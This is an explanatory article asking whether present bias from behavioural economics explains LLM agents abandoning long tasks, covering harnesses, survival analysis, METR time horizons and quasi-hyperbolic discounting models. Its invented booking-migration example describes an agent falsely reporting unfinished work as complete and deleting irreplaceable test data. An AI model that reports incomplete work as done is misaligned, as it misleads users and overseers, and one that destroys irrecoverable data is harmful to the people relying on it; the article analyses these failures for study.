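# Does present bias explain why LLM agents abandon long tasks, and would checkpoints or deadlines help?

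## Long-running LLM agents and the ways they stop

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text, run in a loop to complete a task. At each step, it chooses an action, carries it out with a tool such as a web search, code editor or command line, and reads the result. Companies use these agents to write software and analyse data, and a long task can take hundreds of steps. Some runs end too early, with time and budget left, when the agent declares incomplete work finished or reports that it will go no further.

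People also abandon long tasks. They may work on a thesis for months and then drop it, despite learning nothing new about how much work it takes or what it is worth. Behavioural economists explain part of this by present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate drawbacks and benefits, and they have an exact mathematical model of it. If the model also described LLM agents, we could use it to choose interim goals, rewards and deadlines that keep them working. But runs end for many reasons, and only some end because the agent quits.

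### The loop, the harness and the context window

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness or scaffold, runs the commands the model writes, returns their output, stores notes, retries after failures and enforces limits on steps, time or money. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) distinguish the harness from the agent because the same model can complete longer tasks with a better harness. They consider it an open problem how much of the ability to finish long tasks comes from the model and how much from the harness.

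The harness also determines when a run ends, and in many harnesses this happens as soon as the model sends a message without a tool call. An agent that writes a progress note without a tool call therefore ends its run, even if the note lists the work it will do next. A count of how often agents quit can mistake this kind of formatting error for a decision to stop.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The instructions, the agent's commands and all their output share this space. If a window holds 200,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the window is full after 100 steps, and an agent on a 200-step task needs some way to continue after that.

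One way to keep a long run going is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the older part of the run and replaces the original text with the summary, usually keeping the latest steps in full. The alternative is a context reset. The agent writes a handover document, such as a file that lists what it has done and what remains, and the harness starts a new context with only the original instructions and that document. After a reset, the agent can draw on its earlier work only through what it wrote down and what it can find again with its tools.

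Both methods lose information. Chen and colleagues note that summarising can let an agent work through a long task with a short context, but risks introducing errors. If a summary omits unfinished items, the agent may have no sign that they exist and may stop before completing them.

### One task, five endings

In an invented example, a hotel company asks an agent to move its booking system from an old database library to a new one. Forty files use the old library. Converting each one takes about five steps (open the file, find the old calls, rewrite them, run the tests, repair what broke), so the whole task takes about 200 steps. The work is complete when no file uses the old library and every test passes. The harness allows 400 steps. After 120 steps, the agent has converted 24 files, and the run can then end in five ways.

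If the agent completes the task, it converts the other 16 files, runs all the tests at around step 200, sees them pass and reports that it is done.

In a false finish, the agent declares a half-finished job done. For example, it reports at step 121 that the whole system now uses the new library, while 16 files still call the old one. Chen and colleagues list this among the typical failures of agents on tasks that last hours.

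The agent may also give up explicitly. With about 280 steps left, it reports that 24 files are ready and 16 are not, and recommends that an engineer take over. This leaves as much work undone as the false finish, but the company knows the work is incomplete.

An agent can also stall, meaning it keeps working but makes no progress. For example, when a test for file 25 fails, the agent changes a line, reruns the test, sees it fail, undoes the change and tries something nearly identical. It repeats this until the harness ends the run at step 400.

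Finally, the agent may make an error that rules out success. It might free disk space by deleting a folder that contains the only copy of the sample bookings the tests depend on, which no later step can recover. The run may still continue for another 80 steps, and the agent may then give up or even report success. A researcher who sorts runs only by their last message will therefore misclassify this run, because the deletion decided the outcome long before the run ended.

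Present bias is a theory about choices, so it can explain only those runs in which the agent chose to stop, such as when it explicitly gave up. It doesn't explain the deletion, after which nothing the agent chose could have saved the task. Stalls don't count as choosing to stop either, because the harness ends the run, but some are borderline. An agent that repeats a failing test is not putting anything off, whereas one that keeps tidying easy files and never opens the hard one is putting off work at every step. Economists would call this procrastination, and present bias can produce it.

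The false finish is difficult to interpret because the final message can be word for word the same whatever the cause. If the list of 16 remaining files is in the context window and the agent reports completion anyway, it may well have chosen to stop short, although it may also have overlooked the list. If compaction dropped the list, the agent stopped because it was wrong about what remained, and a perfectly patient agent with the same summary would probably have stopped at the same step. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to check the run's log for the text the agent had available when it stopped, and even that may not show which case occurred.

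Abandonment means stopping by choice before the goal is reached, with time and budget left. It covers explicit giving up and those false finishes in which the agent had the unfinished work in view and chose to stop. Abandonment is not always a sign of bias. If the agent discovers at step 120 that the new library lacks a function the other 16 files need, quitting is sensible, and an unbiased agent would do it too. Present bias is needed only to explain a narrower case, in which an agent planned at the start to do all 40 files, has learned nothing new since, and quits anyway. Economists call such a change of plan time-inconsistent.

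### Counting when runs stop

The total number of abandoned runs gives little information about why agents stop, but the timing gives more. Statisticians who study patient survival or machine wear have two standard tools for analyzing timing. The hazard rate is the probability that an agent stops at a given step if it has not stopped already. The survival curve shows the share of all runs still going after each step. The table applies both to 100 invented runs of the booking task, in blocks of 40 steps, assuming that the agent in each run either completes the task at step 200 or abandons it earlier.

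| Steps | Runs going at the start | Runs abandoned | Hazard rate for the block | Share not abandoned by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90% |
| 41–80 | 90 | 18 | 20% | 72% |
| 81–120 | 72 | 18 | 25% | 54% |
| 121–160 | 54 | 9 | 17% | 45% |
| 161–200 | 45 | 3 | 7% | 42% |

Eighteen agents quit between steps 41 and 80, and another 18 between steps 81 and 120. The hazard rate rises all the same, from 20% to 25%, because fewer runs were left to quit. In symbols, if d of the n runs still going stop in block t, the hazard is h(t) = d/n, and the share that survives is the product of the chances of getting through each block so far:

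S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

For the first three blocks this gives 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.54, the figure in the last column.

A steep survival curve alone is weak evidence of anything like declining patience. If an agent has a constant 1% chance of quitting at each step, only about 13% of its runs would last 200 steps (0.99 to the power of 200 is 0.134), even though it is no more likely to quit at step 190 than at step 10. A hazard that changes during the run, like the hump in the middle of the table, would need a further explanation. Present bias is one candidate. But in the invented numbers used earlier, the context window also fills up at step 100, in the same block where the hazard peaks, so a loss of information would fit just as well.

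In real data, some runs end for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices. Suppose a server crash kills 12 of the 72 runs that reach step 81. Only 60 can then quit in that block, and if 18 do, the hazard is 30% rather than 25%. Statisticians call the 12 lost runs censored, meaning they are counted up to the crash and then dropped from the calculation. This correction works if the lost runs were about as likely to end in quitting as the others. That assumption is reasonable for a server crash but doubtful for runs that stall and hit the step limit, because an agent may stall on the same tasks it would otherwise have abandoned.

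### How long a task agents can finish now

The best-known measure of this is the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For some tasks it has to rely on expert estimates. It then runs each AI agent on the tasks, usually six times per task, and fits a curve that gives the probability of success for each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that probability is one half. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the best models had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

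METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Drawing on coverage by The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is 48 times the March 2025 figure.

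The week is only a rough figure. Most human times in the new set of tasks are estimates, according to Faisal, and METR considered any measurement above 16 hours on the previous set unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that different assumptions change the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

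The horizon's unit is human working time, so a horizon of a week does not mean that the agent runs for a week. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Chen and colleagues instead use "horizon" to mean the number of steps in a task. The booking task can be measured in steps, in an engineer's hours or in the agent's minutes, and a model of quitting has to specify which of these is supposed to deter the agent. Difficulty also does not rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for them barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, and then climbs for longer tasks. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour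 tasks.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR reports that performance drops substantially when it judges the results as a whole. The drop may be very large in ordinary use. Faisal cites an estimate by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal company data, that the real tasks models finish 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

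A time horizon is based on successes and contains little information about how the other runs failed. The blog post *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that in METR's original study, some people quit, some reached the eight-hour limit and others handed in a wrong answer, whereas the models' failures were all wrong answers. Some of those answers may have been honest mistakes and others false finishes, but both count equally as failures in the success rate.

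Agents that can do a week of human work on a good run still stop early on other runs, and the length of task they can manage does not explain why. Can researchers measure an agent's present bias beforehand and use it to predict which agents will abandon a long task? And what would keep them working: the checkpoints, deadlines and rewards that economists prescribe for people, or changes to the harness that have nothing to do with patience?

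## Quasi-hyperbolic present bias: definition and examples

People care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it, and a chore next month bothers them less than the same chore today. Economists describe this with a discount function, which gives the weight a person puts now on a cost or benefit that arrives after t periods. A period can be a day, a year or one step of a task. Present bias is a particular shape of this function. The shape determines whether someone who makes a plan will still want to follow it later.

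### Three discount functions

Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which a benefit t periods away gets the weight δ^t, where δ, the long-run discount factor, is at most 1. Each further period of delay reduces the benefit's value by the same proportion, which is 1% when δ = 0.99.

People's answers to survey questions don't fit a constant discount rate. *Procrastination with Variable Present Bias* (Gravin, Immorlica and colleagues, 2016) cites a survey in which the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later instead of $15 today. The median answer was $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after a decade. If the first answer reflected a constant monthly rate, $100 a year from now would be worth only about $3 today, but the second answer implies it is worth $30. People seem to discount the near future more steeply than the far future.

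The simplest version of hyperbolic discounting gives a reward delayed by t the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. Psychologists developed such curves to describe how animals choose between sooner and later rewards, then found that the curves also described people's choices.

The β–δ rule, or quasi-hyperbolic discounting, is a simpler approximation. Anything that happens now has a weight of 1, and anything after a delay of t periods has a weight of βδ^t. If u₀ is what the person experiences now and u₁, u₂ and so on are what they experience later, the total value is

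U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The parameter β, between 0 and 1, measures present bias. It applies once, to everything in the future. If β = 1, the rule is exponential discounting.

| Delay in periods | Exponential, δ = 0.99 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.1 | β–δ, β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
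| 50 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

In the last column, the value falls by nearly a third in the first period and by only 1% in each period after that. A person with these weights is very impatient when a choice involves today, but quite patient when it involves only later periods.

### How a preference reverses

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) illustrate present bias with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They expect that almost everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on 1 February, but that on 1 April most people would put the work off until 15 April.

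On 1 February, a person with β = 0.8 and, for simplicity, δ = 1 gives both dates a weight of 0.8, because both are in the future. The seven hours feel like 5.6 and the eight hours like 6.4, so the person plans to work on 1 April. On that day, the seven hours count in full while the eight hours still feel like 6.4, so the person now prefers to wait. Only the date has changed, and waiting adds an hour of work. The same reversal happens for any β below 7/8.

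An exponential discounter can't change their choice in this way as the date approaches. Suppose 1 April is s days away. The person compares 7δ^s with 8δ^(s+14), and dividing both by δ^s leaves 7 against 8δ^14. This comparison doesn't depend on s, so the person makes the same choice on every date. A very impatient exponential discounter, with a daily δ below about 0.99, would put the work off until 15 April, but would already have chosen that date in February.

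The hyperbolic curve also produces a reversal, but earlier. With k = 0.015 per day, the person switches to the later date about a month before 1 April, whereas under the β–δ rule with δ = 1 they switch only on 1 April. The β–δ rule therefore separates "now" sharply from "later", and whoever applies it has to decide how long "now" lasts.

### Where the model came from

The formula comes from research on saving, where Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, used it to model generations that care about their descendants, but less than about themselves. In their model, β was the discount that one generation applied to all later ones.

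*Procrastination and Obedience* (Akerlof, 1991) described this conflict within a single person. Akerlof had a package to send and put it off day after day, each time intending to send it the next day. Each delay did little harm, but the harm added up. Akerlof attributed the delays to giving extra weight to the burden of acting today, which is the β–δ rule with δ = 1, though he didn't use those terms.

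Laibson (1997) coined the name "quasi-hyperbolic" in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, which applied the formula to household saving. The consumers in his model foresee that they will be tempted to spend, and protect themselves by holding assets that are hard to sell quickly, such as houses and pensions. O'Donoghue and Rabin then introduced the term "present-biased preferences" and compared people who foresee their bias with people who don't, to see how much that foresight matters.

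O'Donoghue and Rabin's 1999 model covers only a task that a person does once, in a single period. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) models projects with two stages, which makes it possible to study people who start a project and never finish it.

### Naive and sophisticated agents

A naive agent believes that its future choices will follow its present wishes. A sophisticated agent has the same bias but predicts its future choices correctly. Laibson (2018), in the lecture notes *Intertemporal Choice Theory*, gives an example in which this distinction matters a lot. An agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 has to complete a project by a deadline, say, period 10. The cost of doing it is 1.5 in period 1 and is multiplied by 1.5 every period, so it is 2.25 in period 2, and so on.

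An unbiased agent does the project at once, at a cost of 1.5. The naive agent compares 1.5 now with half of the period 2 cost of 2.25, which is about 1.1, and decides to do the project in period 2. In period 2 it makes the same kind of comparison and waits again. It finally does the project in period 10, at a cost of 57.7.

The sophisticated agent works backwards from the deadline. It would wait in period 9, so waiting in period 8 would mean waiting until period 10. Half of period 10's 57.7 is 28.8, which is more than the 25.6 it would incur in period 8, so it would act then. Knowing that, it would wait in period 7, and the pattern alternates all the way back. It therefore does the project in period 2 and incurs 2.25. The other agent has the same preferences but incurs about 26 times as much.

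O'Donoghue and Rabin show that foresight can hurt a present-biased agent when the reward is immediate and the cost comes later. A sophisticated agent that expects to give in to a temptation tomorrow has less reason to resist it today, while a naive agent may hold out because it expects to keep resisting.

Most people are probably somewhere between fully sophisticated and fully naive. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a partially naive person with a second parameter, β̂, which is the present bias the person expects to have in future. A fully sophisticated person has β̂ = β, a fully naive person has β̂ = 1, and a partially naive person has a β̂ between β and 1.

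Only agents with some foresight want commitment, meaning a way to bind their own future choices. In Laibson's exercise example, exercise takes effort valued at 6 on the day and brings a benefit of 8 later, and β is 1/2. Exercising today is worth −6 + 4 = −2, so the agent skips it. Exercising tomorrow is worth half of −6 + 8, or 1, so the agent would like to do it then. Suppose a contract imposes a later fine of 5 for skipping tomorrow's session. When tomorrow comes, skipping will be worth −2.5 and exercising −2, so the agent will exercise. A sophisticated agent would sign the contract. A naive agent sees no use for it because it already expects to exercise, and an unbiased agent has no use for it because it will exercise anyway.

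This is why economists treat a demand for commitment as evidence of present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin point to people who join Christmas clubs, savings schemes that lock money away until December. But Laibson notes that few people buy commitment for its own sake, and that most commitment comes as part of something else, such as a mortgage with fixed monthly payments. Commitment costs money and removes flexibility, and partially naive people underestimate how much they need it. So someone who turns down a commitment may still be strongly present-biased.

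### Tasks as graphs

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) describes all these cases with one kind of diagram. A task is a graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). Each node is a state of the work, and each edge is a step from one state to another and has a cost. In the booking task described earlier, an edge could lead from the node where 24 files are converted to the node where 25 are. The agent starts at node s and tries to reach the goal node t.

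At each node, the agent looks at every path to the goal. It counts the cost of the first edge in full and multiplies the cost of all later edges by β. It takes the first edge of the path with the lowest total, then repeats the calculation from its new position and may switch to a different path. The agent is naive, meaning it doesn't expect to switch. Kleinberg and Oren set δ = 1 to isolate the effect of β.

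In their opening example, β is 1/2 and the agent can take three paths, with edge costs of 16, 2 and 2; 8, 8 and 8; or 8, 2 and 16. The second and third paths share their first edge. At the start, the agent perceives the total costs as 18, 16 and 17, so it takes the shared edge and plans to follow the second path. After that edge, the rest of the second path appears to cost 8 + 4 = 12 and the rest of the third 2 + 8 = 10, so the agent switches to the third. Its total cost is 26, compared with 24 for the path it had planned and 20 for the lowest-cost path.

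#### Procrastination

Akerlof's package example fits the same framework. Suppose sending the package takes 10 units of trouble, each day of delay adds 1, and it has to go out by day 30. With β = 0.8, the agent weighs sending it today at 10 and sending it tomorrow at 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 9, so it waits. The comparison is the same every day, so the agent keeps waiting until day 30 and ends up with 39 units of trouble instead of 10.

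Anyone with β above 0.9 sends the package on the first day, and anyone with β below that sends it on the last. Kleinberg and Oren also prove that if a present-biased agent's total cost is exponentially higher than necessary, the task must contain a large structure of this kind, in which the agent can repeatedly choose to finish now or put it off.

#### Abandonment

So far the agent had to reach the goal eventually. To let it quit, Kleinberg and Oren put a reward at the goal. The agent multiplies this reward by β because it comes after the current step. At each node, it gives up if even the best remaining path seems to cost more than the discounted reward.

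Their example has two steps, which take 1 and 4 units of effort, and a reward of 7. With β = 1/2, the agent halves any effort or reward that isn't immediate. At the start, the total effort looks like 1 + 2 = 3 and the reward looks like 3.5, so the agent takes the first step. The second step is then immediate and counts as the full 4, while the reward still looks like 3.5, so the agent quits. It has spent 1 unit of effort for no reward and given up a task that would have left it 2 better off overall, even though it knew from the beginning how much effort each step would take.

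A stronger bias does not always make this worse, because agents waste effort only when β is between 1/3 and 4/7 (about 0.57). Below that range the agent never starts, and above it the agent finishes. The order of the steps also matters, as a calculation with the same total cost and reward shows.

| Costs of the two steps | Never starts | Starts and then quits | Finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 4 | β below 0.33 | β from 0.33 to 0.57 | β above 0.57 |
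| 2.5, then 2.5 | β below 0.56 | never | β above 0.56 |
| 4, then 1 | β below 0.67 | never | β above 0.67 |

Putting the hard step first deters more agents from starting, but nobody who starts gives up. O'Donoghue and Rabin find something similar in their model of long projects, where people can also put off each stage indefinitely. Naive people start and fail to finish when the later stage is harder. If they can divide the work themselves, they tend to leave more of it for the later stage. For example, someone who must work 12 hours over two days, with a limit of eight hours a day, is drawn to doing four hours now and eight later. Unbiased and fully sophisticated people never start a project they will not finish.

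This limits what present bias can explain in the booking task. If every file were equally hard and the agent had to convert them all without a break, an agent willing to convert the first file would also convert the last, because the remaining cost falls with each file while the reward stays the same. Present bias would make it quit at file 25 only if the work ahead got harder, for instance because the agent had left the hardest files until the end. In progress tasks, where the agent also chooses how much to do in each step, a present-biased agent makes the later steps harder itself by putting off work.

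With a fixed β, an agent that faces the same costs and reward also makes the same choices every time, so a hundred identical runs would all stop at the same step. Gravin and colleagues object to this behaviour and let the bias vary at random from one step to the next. In one of their examples, the agent has no bias with probability 1/3 and otherwise treats present costs as three times as large as they are. In the package example, this agent would send the package after an average delay of about two days. Random bias is closer to how people behave, and it would also spread out the stopping times of repeated runs. But with enough freedom to choose the distribution of biases, a researcher could fit many different survival curves.

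### Other reasons to stop early

An agent that starts and then stops may have no present bias at all. Four other explanations can produce much the same record.

Plain impatience, a low δ, is the easiest to confuse with a low β because both make an agent prefer sooner rewards. But an exponential discounter doesn't quit midway when nothing has changed. If it starts a task, the value of carrying on must have been high enough to justify the first step, and carrying on is still worthwhile after that step is done. Take the task with costs of 1 and 4 and a reward of 7, and an agent with β = 1 and δ = 0.7. Counting the reward one period after the last step, the task is worth −1 + 0.7 × (−4 + 0.7 × 7) = −0.37 to this agent, so it never starts. If someone else did the first step, it would finish. Akagi and Kurashima (2026) prove in *Delta Matters* that exponential discounters never abandon progress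 tasks midway, whatever their δ. When β is below 1, however, a lower δ makes midway quitting more likely. A preference for $15 today over $20 in a month could come from a low β or a low δ, so a researcher also has to offer the same pair with both dates moved equally far into the future and see whether the preference changes.

An agent with short lookahead, or myopia, doesn't see far enough ahead. Suppose a task has four steps that take 1, 1, 1 and 10 units of effort, with a reward worth 8 units, and the agent sees the reward but only the next two steps. It starts the task, then quits before the third step, when the last step comes into view. This looks like present bias, including the wasted effort, but the agent didn't know about the last step when it made its plan. Showing it all four steps at the outset would fix its behaviour, because it would never start, whereas a present-biased agent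 can see every step and still quit partway.

The reward may also be too small to justify the work. If the task takes 5 units of effort in total and the reward is worth 4 of those units, an unbiased agent should refuse it. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, people don't start projects that aren't worth doing, so a person who starts one must have thought it worthwhile. An LLM agent starts because a user told it to. If it stops after ten steps, it may never have had a plan to finish, and without such a plan there is no change of mind to explain. To detect time-inconsistency, a researcher would need a record of what the agent intended at the start and evidence that this record guided its actions.

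New information can also make quitting the right choice, as with the missing library function in the booking task. An LLM agent on a long task gets new information at almost every step, from error messages and test results. This makes new information the hardest of the four explanations to exclude outside a controlled experiment, where the researcher can fix all the costs in advance and tell the agent what they are.

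### Estimates of β and δ for people

Economists can estimate β and δ from how people borrow and save. Most American households carry high-interest credit card debt from month to month, which suggests impatience, yet they also build up a good deal of wealth for retirement, which suggests patience. To explain both behaviors, Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle*, simulated households earning, borrowing and saving over a lifetime, and looked for the parameters that reproduced 16 figures on debt and wealth at different ages. The best fit was β = 0.53 and δ = 0.99, with a period of one year. A household with these parameters values anything a year away at about half its worth today, but takes off only 1% for each year after that.

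The result depends on the assumed credit card interest rate. Laibson and colleagues report a slightly different estimate, β = 0.50, in a 2023 working paper. They find that with a rate of 12% a year after inflation, exponential discounting could match the debt or the wealth, but not both. With a rate such as 6%, β is close to 1. The main estimate applies only to households headed by someone who finished high school but not college. The working paper gives β = 0.83 for college graduates and 0.27 for people who did not finish high school.

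Experiments tend to find weaker present bias. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combines 86 studies. It estimates β at 0.938 for money (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972) after correcting for selective reporting, and at 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Present bias for effort, meaning real work that participants do, is stronger than for money but weaker than for things people consume. Laibson and colleagues cite one experiment in which students had a β of 0.97 for money and 0.89 for effort, and two others that found 0.83 and 0.82 for effort.

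Money may give a higher β because people don't usually spend it the moment they receive it. Getting $20 today rather than next week may not change what a person eats or does today, so the choice can miss a bias about immediate experience. But the gap between money and other rewards may be smaller than it seems. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from one type of experiment and found that the kind of reward explained more of the variation than anything else, though less so after correcting for selective reporting. *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (2021), an earlier version of Cheung and colleagues' analysis, also found that university students were less biased than the general adult population, and that whether the choices were real or hypothetical made no significant difference.

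These differences can change the model's predictions. In the two-step task with costs of 1 and 4, a person with the household estimate of 0.53 would start and then quit, while a person with any of the student estimates for effort would finish. The comparison is loose, because the household estimate treats a year as one period and the steps of a task may last minutes. To predict whether someone will abandon a task, a researcher would need a β measured on effort, with periods about as long as the task's steps.

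## When a present-biased agent quits: the closed-form model

In the two-step task with costs of 1 and 4, the agent could only take or refuse each step. In many tasks it also chooses how much to do in each step, so doing too little at the beginning can make the end harder. *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias* (Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima, 2023) models such tasks and derives a formula for the exact step at which a present-biased agent quits.

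### The progress task

The agent has T steps to raise its progress from 0 to a goal θ. It receives a reward R if it reaches θ in time and nothing otherwise. Its progress after t steps, x_t, can never decrease. Akagi and colleagues give the examples of exercising for 30 hours in a month, selling a million dollars' worth of goods in a year and completing a thesis in six months.

Making progress of Δ in a single step takes Δ^α units of effort, where α is greater than 1, so steady work takes less total effort than bursts. With α = 2, ten units of progress take 100 units of effort in one step, but only 10 if the agent makes one unit of progress in each of ten steps. The larger α is, the more effort bursts take relative to steady work.

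The agent is naive and makes a new plan before every step, as in Kleinberg and Oren's graphs. In a general graph, a researcher has to simulate these choices one by one to find out where the agent ends up. In the progress task, x_t can be any non-negative number, so there are infinitely many states, but the cost function is simple enough that a researcher can compute the agent's whole path in advance.

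Suppose the agent is about to take step t and has made progress x_{t−1} so far. A plan is a list y_t, y_{t+1}, …, y_T of the progress it would have after each remaining step. The perceived cost of the plan is

(1/β)(y_t − x_{t−1})^α + (y_{t+1} − y_t)^α + … + (y_T − y_{T−1})^α − R,

where the agent subtracts R only if the plan reaches the goal. The formula multiplies the current cost by 1/β, whereas the β–δ rule multiplies everything later by β. With δ = 1 the two versions lead to the same choices, since one is simply the other divided by β. An agent with β = 0.25 therefore counts its current effort four times.

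The agent can also quit, which has zero cost and zero reward. It keeps working only if some plan that reaches the goal has a perceived cost of at most R.

### Finding the cheapest plan

Akagi and colleagues find the cheapest plan with two standard inequalities. One of them, Jensen's inequality, shows how the agent spreads the work it leaves for later. When a cost curve bends upwards, splitting a fixed amount of work into equal steps costs no more than splitting it into the same number of unequal ones. With α = 2, nine units over three steps cost 27 if the agent does three in each, but 35 if it does one, three and five. The agent gives all later steps the same weight, so it plans to spread the later work evenly. If n = T − t steps remain after the current one, b units of later work cost b^α / n^(α−1).

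The agent still has to decide how much to do now. If it does a units now and leaves b for later, it perceives a cost of

a^α / β + b^α / n^(α−1).

Hölder's inequality, which puts a limit on sums of products, gives the lowest value this expression can take when a + b is fixed:

(a + b)^α / (n + γ)^(α−1), where γ = β^(1/(α−1)).

The agent reaches this minimum when a = γ × b/n, where b/n is the amount it plans to do in each later step. It therefore does only a fraction γ of that amount now. When α = 2, γ equals β, so an agent with β = 0.25 does a quarter as much in the current step as it plans to do in each later one.

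The minimum is the cost of doing the outstanding work at an even pace over n + γ steps. To a biased agent, the current step is in effect only a fraction γ of a full step.

### The path and the quitting condition

This split leaves a share

p_t = (T − t) / (T − t + γ)

of the outstanding work for after step t. The work left after t steps is θ multiplied by all these shares, and the agent's progress is

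x_t = θ(1 − p_1 × p_2 × … × p_t).

For an unbiased agent, γ = 1 and the formula reduces to x_t = θt/T, which is an even pace. When γ is smaller, the agent starts slowly and would have to speed up towards the end.

After t steps, the perceived cost of finishing is the remaining work to the power α, divided by (T − t − 1 + γ)^(α−1). The agent quits if this exceeds R. Dividing both sides by θ^α gives the quitting condition

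q_t > R/θ^α, where q_t = (p_1 × … × p_t)^α / (T − t − 1 + γ)^(α−1).

Doing the whole task in a single step would cost θ^α. The right-hand side is the reward as a multiple of that cost, and q_t is the perceived cost of finishing on the same scale. The agent quits after t steps, where t is the smallest number from 0 to T − 1 for which the condition holds. If it holds at t = 0, the agent never starts, and if it never holds, the agent finishes. An agent that has quit doesn't return, because the progress needed for continuing to seem worthwhile rises as the deadline approaches, while its actual progress stays the same.

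### A worked example

A present-biased agent with α = 2 and β = 0.25 has at most T = 4 steps to reach a goal of θ = 10 and earn a reward of R = 50. At an even pace of 2.5 units per step, the total effort is 4 × 6.25 = 25, half the reward. The agent quits when q_t exceeds 50/10² = 0.5.

| Steps done | Progress | q_t | Perceived cost of finishing | True cost of finishing at an even pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
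| 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 31 | 25 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 38 | 28 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 0.54 | 54 | 34 |
| 3 (if it went on) | 3.44 | 1.72 | 172 | 43 |

At the start, finishing seems to cost 31, so the agent begins. It does 0.77 units and plans 3.08 for each of the other three steps. But at the second step, it does only 1.03 units and plans 4.10 for each of the last two.

After two steps the agent has done 18% of the work, at a true cost of 1.6. Doing the rest at an even pace would have a true cost of 34, well below the reward of 50. But the agent quits, because even the plan with the lowest perceived cost, doing 1.64 units now and 6.56 in the last step, seems to cost 54, which is more than the reward. The true cost of that plan is 46.

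Nothing about the task has changed since the start. The agent's only mistake was expecting to work faster in later steps than it ever did.

A larger reward would delay quitting but might not prevent it. This agent never starts for a reward below 31. It quits after one step for rewards between 31 and 38, after two steps for rewards between 38 and 54, and after three steps for rewards between 54 and 172. It finishes only if the reward is above 172, and the actual cost of its path to the goal would then be 47. With a reward of 150, over three times that cost, it would still quit just before the last step, with about a third of the work done.

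### The threshold β0

An agent can quit midway only if finishing seems more expensive at some later point than it did at the start. Otherwise, any reward large enough to make it begin is also large enough to make it finish. Whether this can happen depends on two opposing effects. Each step reduces the work that remains, which makes finishing cheaper, but it also uses up time, which makes the remaining work more concentrated and therefore more expensive. With n = T − t steps left after step t, the change over that step is

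q_t / q_{t−1} = (n / (n + γ))^α × ((n + γ) / (n − 1 + γ))^(α−1).

The first factor, which is below 1, reflects the work done, and the second, which is above 1, reflects the lost time. For an unbiased agent the product is n/(n + 1), so the perceived cost of finishing falls after every step. In the worked example, the third step would reduce the work by a fifth but shrink the time the agent perceives for the rest from 1.25 steps to 0.25, multiplying the perceived cost by 0.64 × 5 = 3.2.

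Akagi and colleagues prove that there is a single threshold, β0, that depends only on α and T. An agent with β below β0 quits midway for some combinations of goal and reward. An agent with β at or above it either never starts or finishes, whatever the goal and reward. To locate the threshold, it is enough to compare the perceived cost at the very start with the perceived cost before the last step. For α = 2 and T = 4, the ratio of the second to the first is

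36 / (β(1 + β)²(2 + β)²(3 + β)).

This ratio is 5.6 at β = 0.25 and falls to 1 at β0 ≈ 0.59. An agent with β = 0.65 would therefore never quit this kind of task midway, although it would do less than a fair share of the work in the early steps.

The threshold falls as the task gets longer, but very slowly. With α = 2, it is about 0.57 for 10 steps, 0.54 for 100 and 0.53 for 1,000. As T grows it approaches

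(1 − 1/α)^(α−1),

which is 0.5 for α = 2, and the remaining gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T. The threshold also never falls below this limit. The limit itself gets smaller as α increases but always stays above 1/e, or about 0.368, where e is Euler's number. Agents with a β of 0.368 or less can therefore quit midway in a progress task of any length from two steps up, whatever the value of α.

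A β below the threshold makes midway quitting possible but doesn't guarantee it. An agent with β = 0.25 finishes the four-step task if the reward is 200 and never starts if the reward is 20. A researcher also needs to know the goal, the reward, the deadline and α to predict what the agent will do, and the reward and effort must be in the same units.

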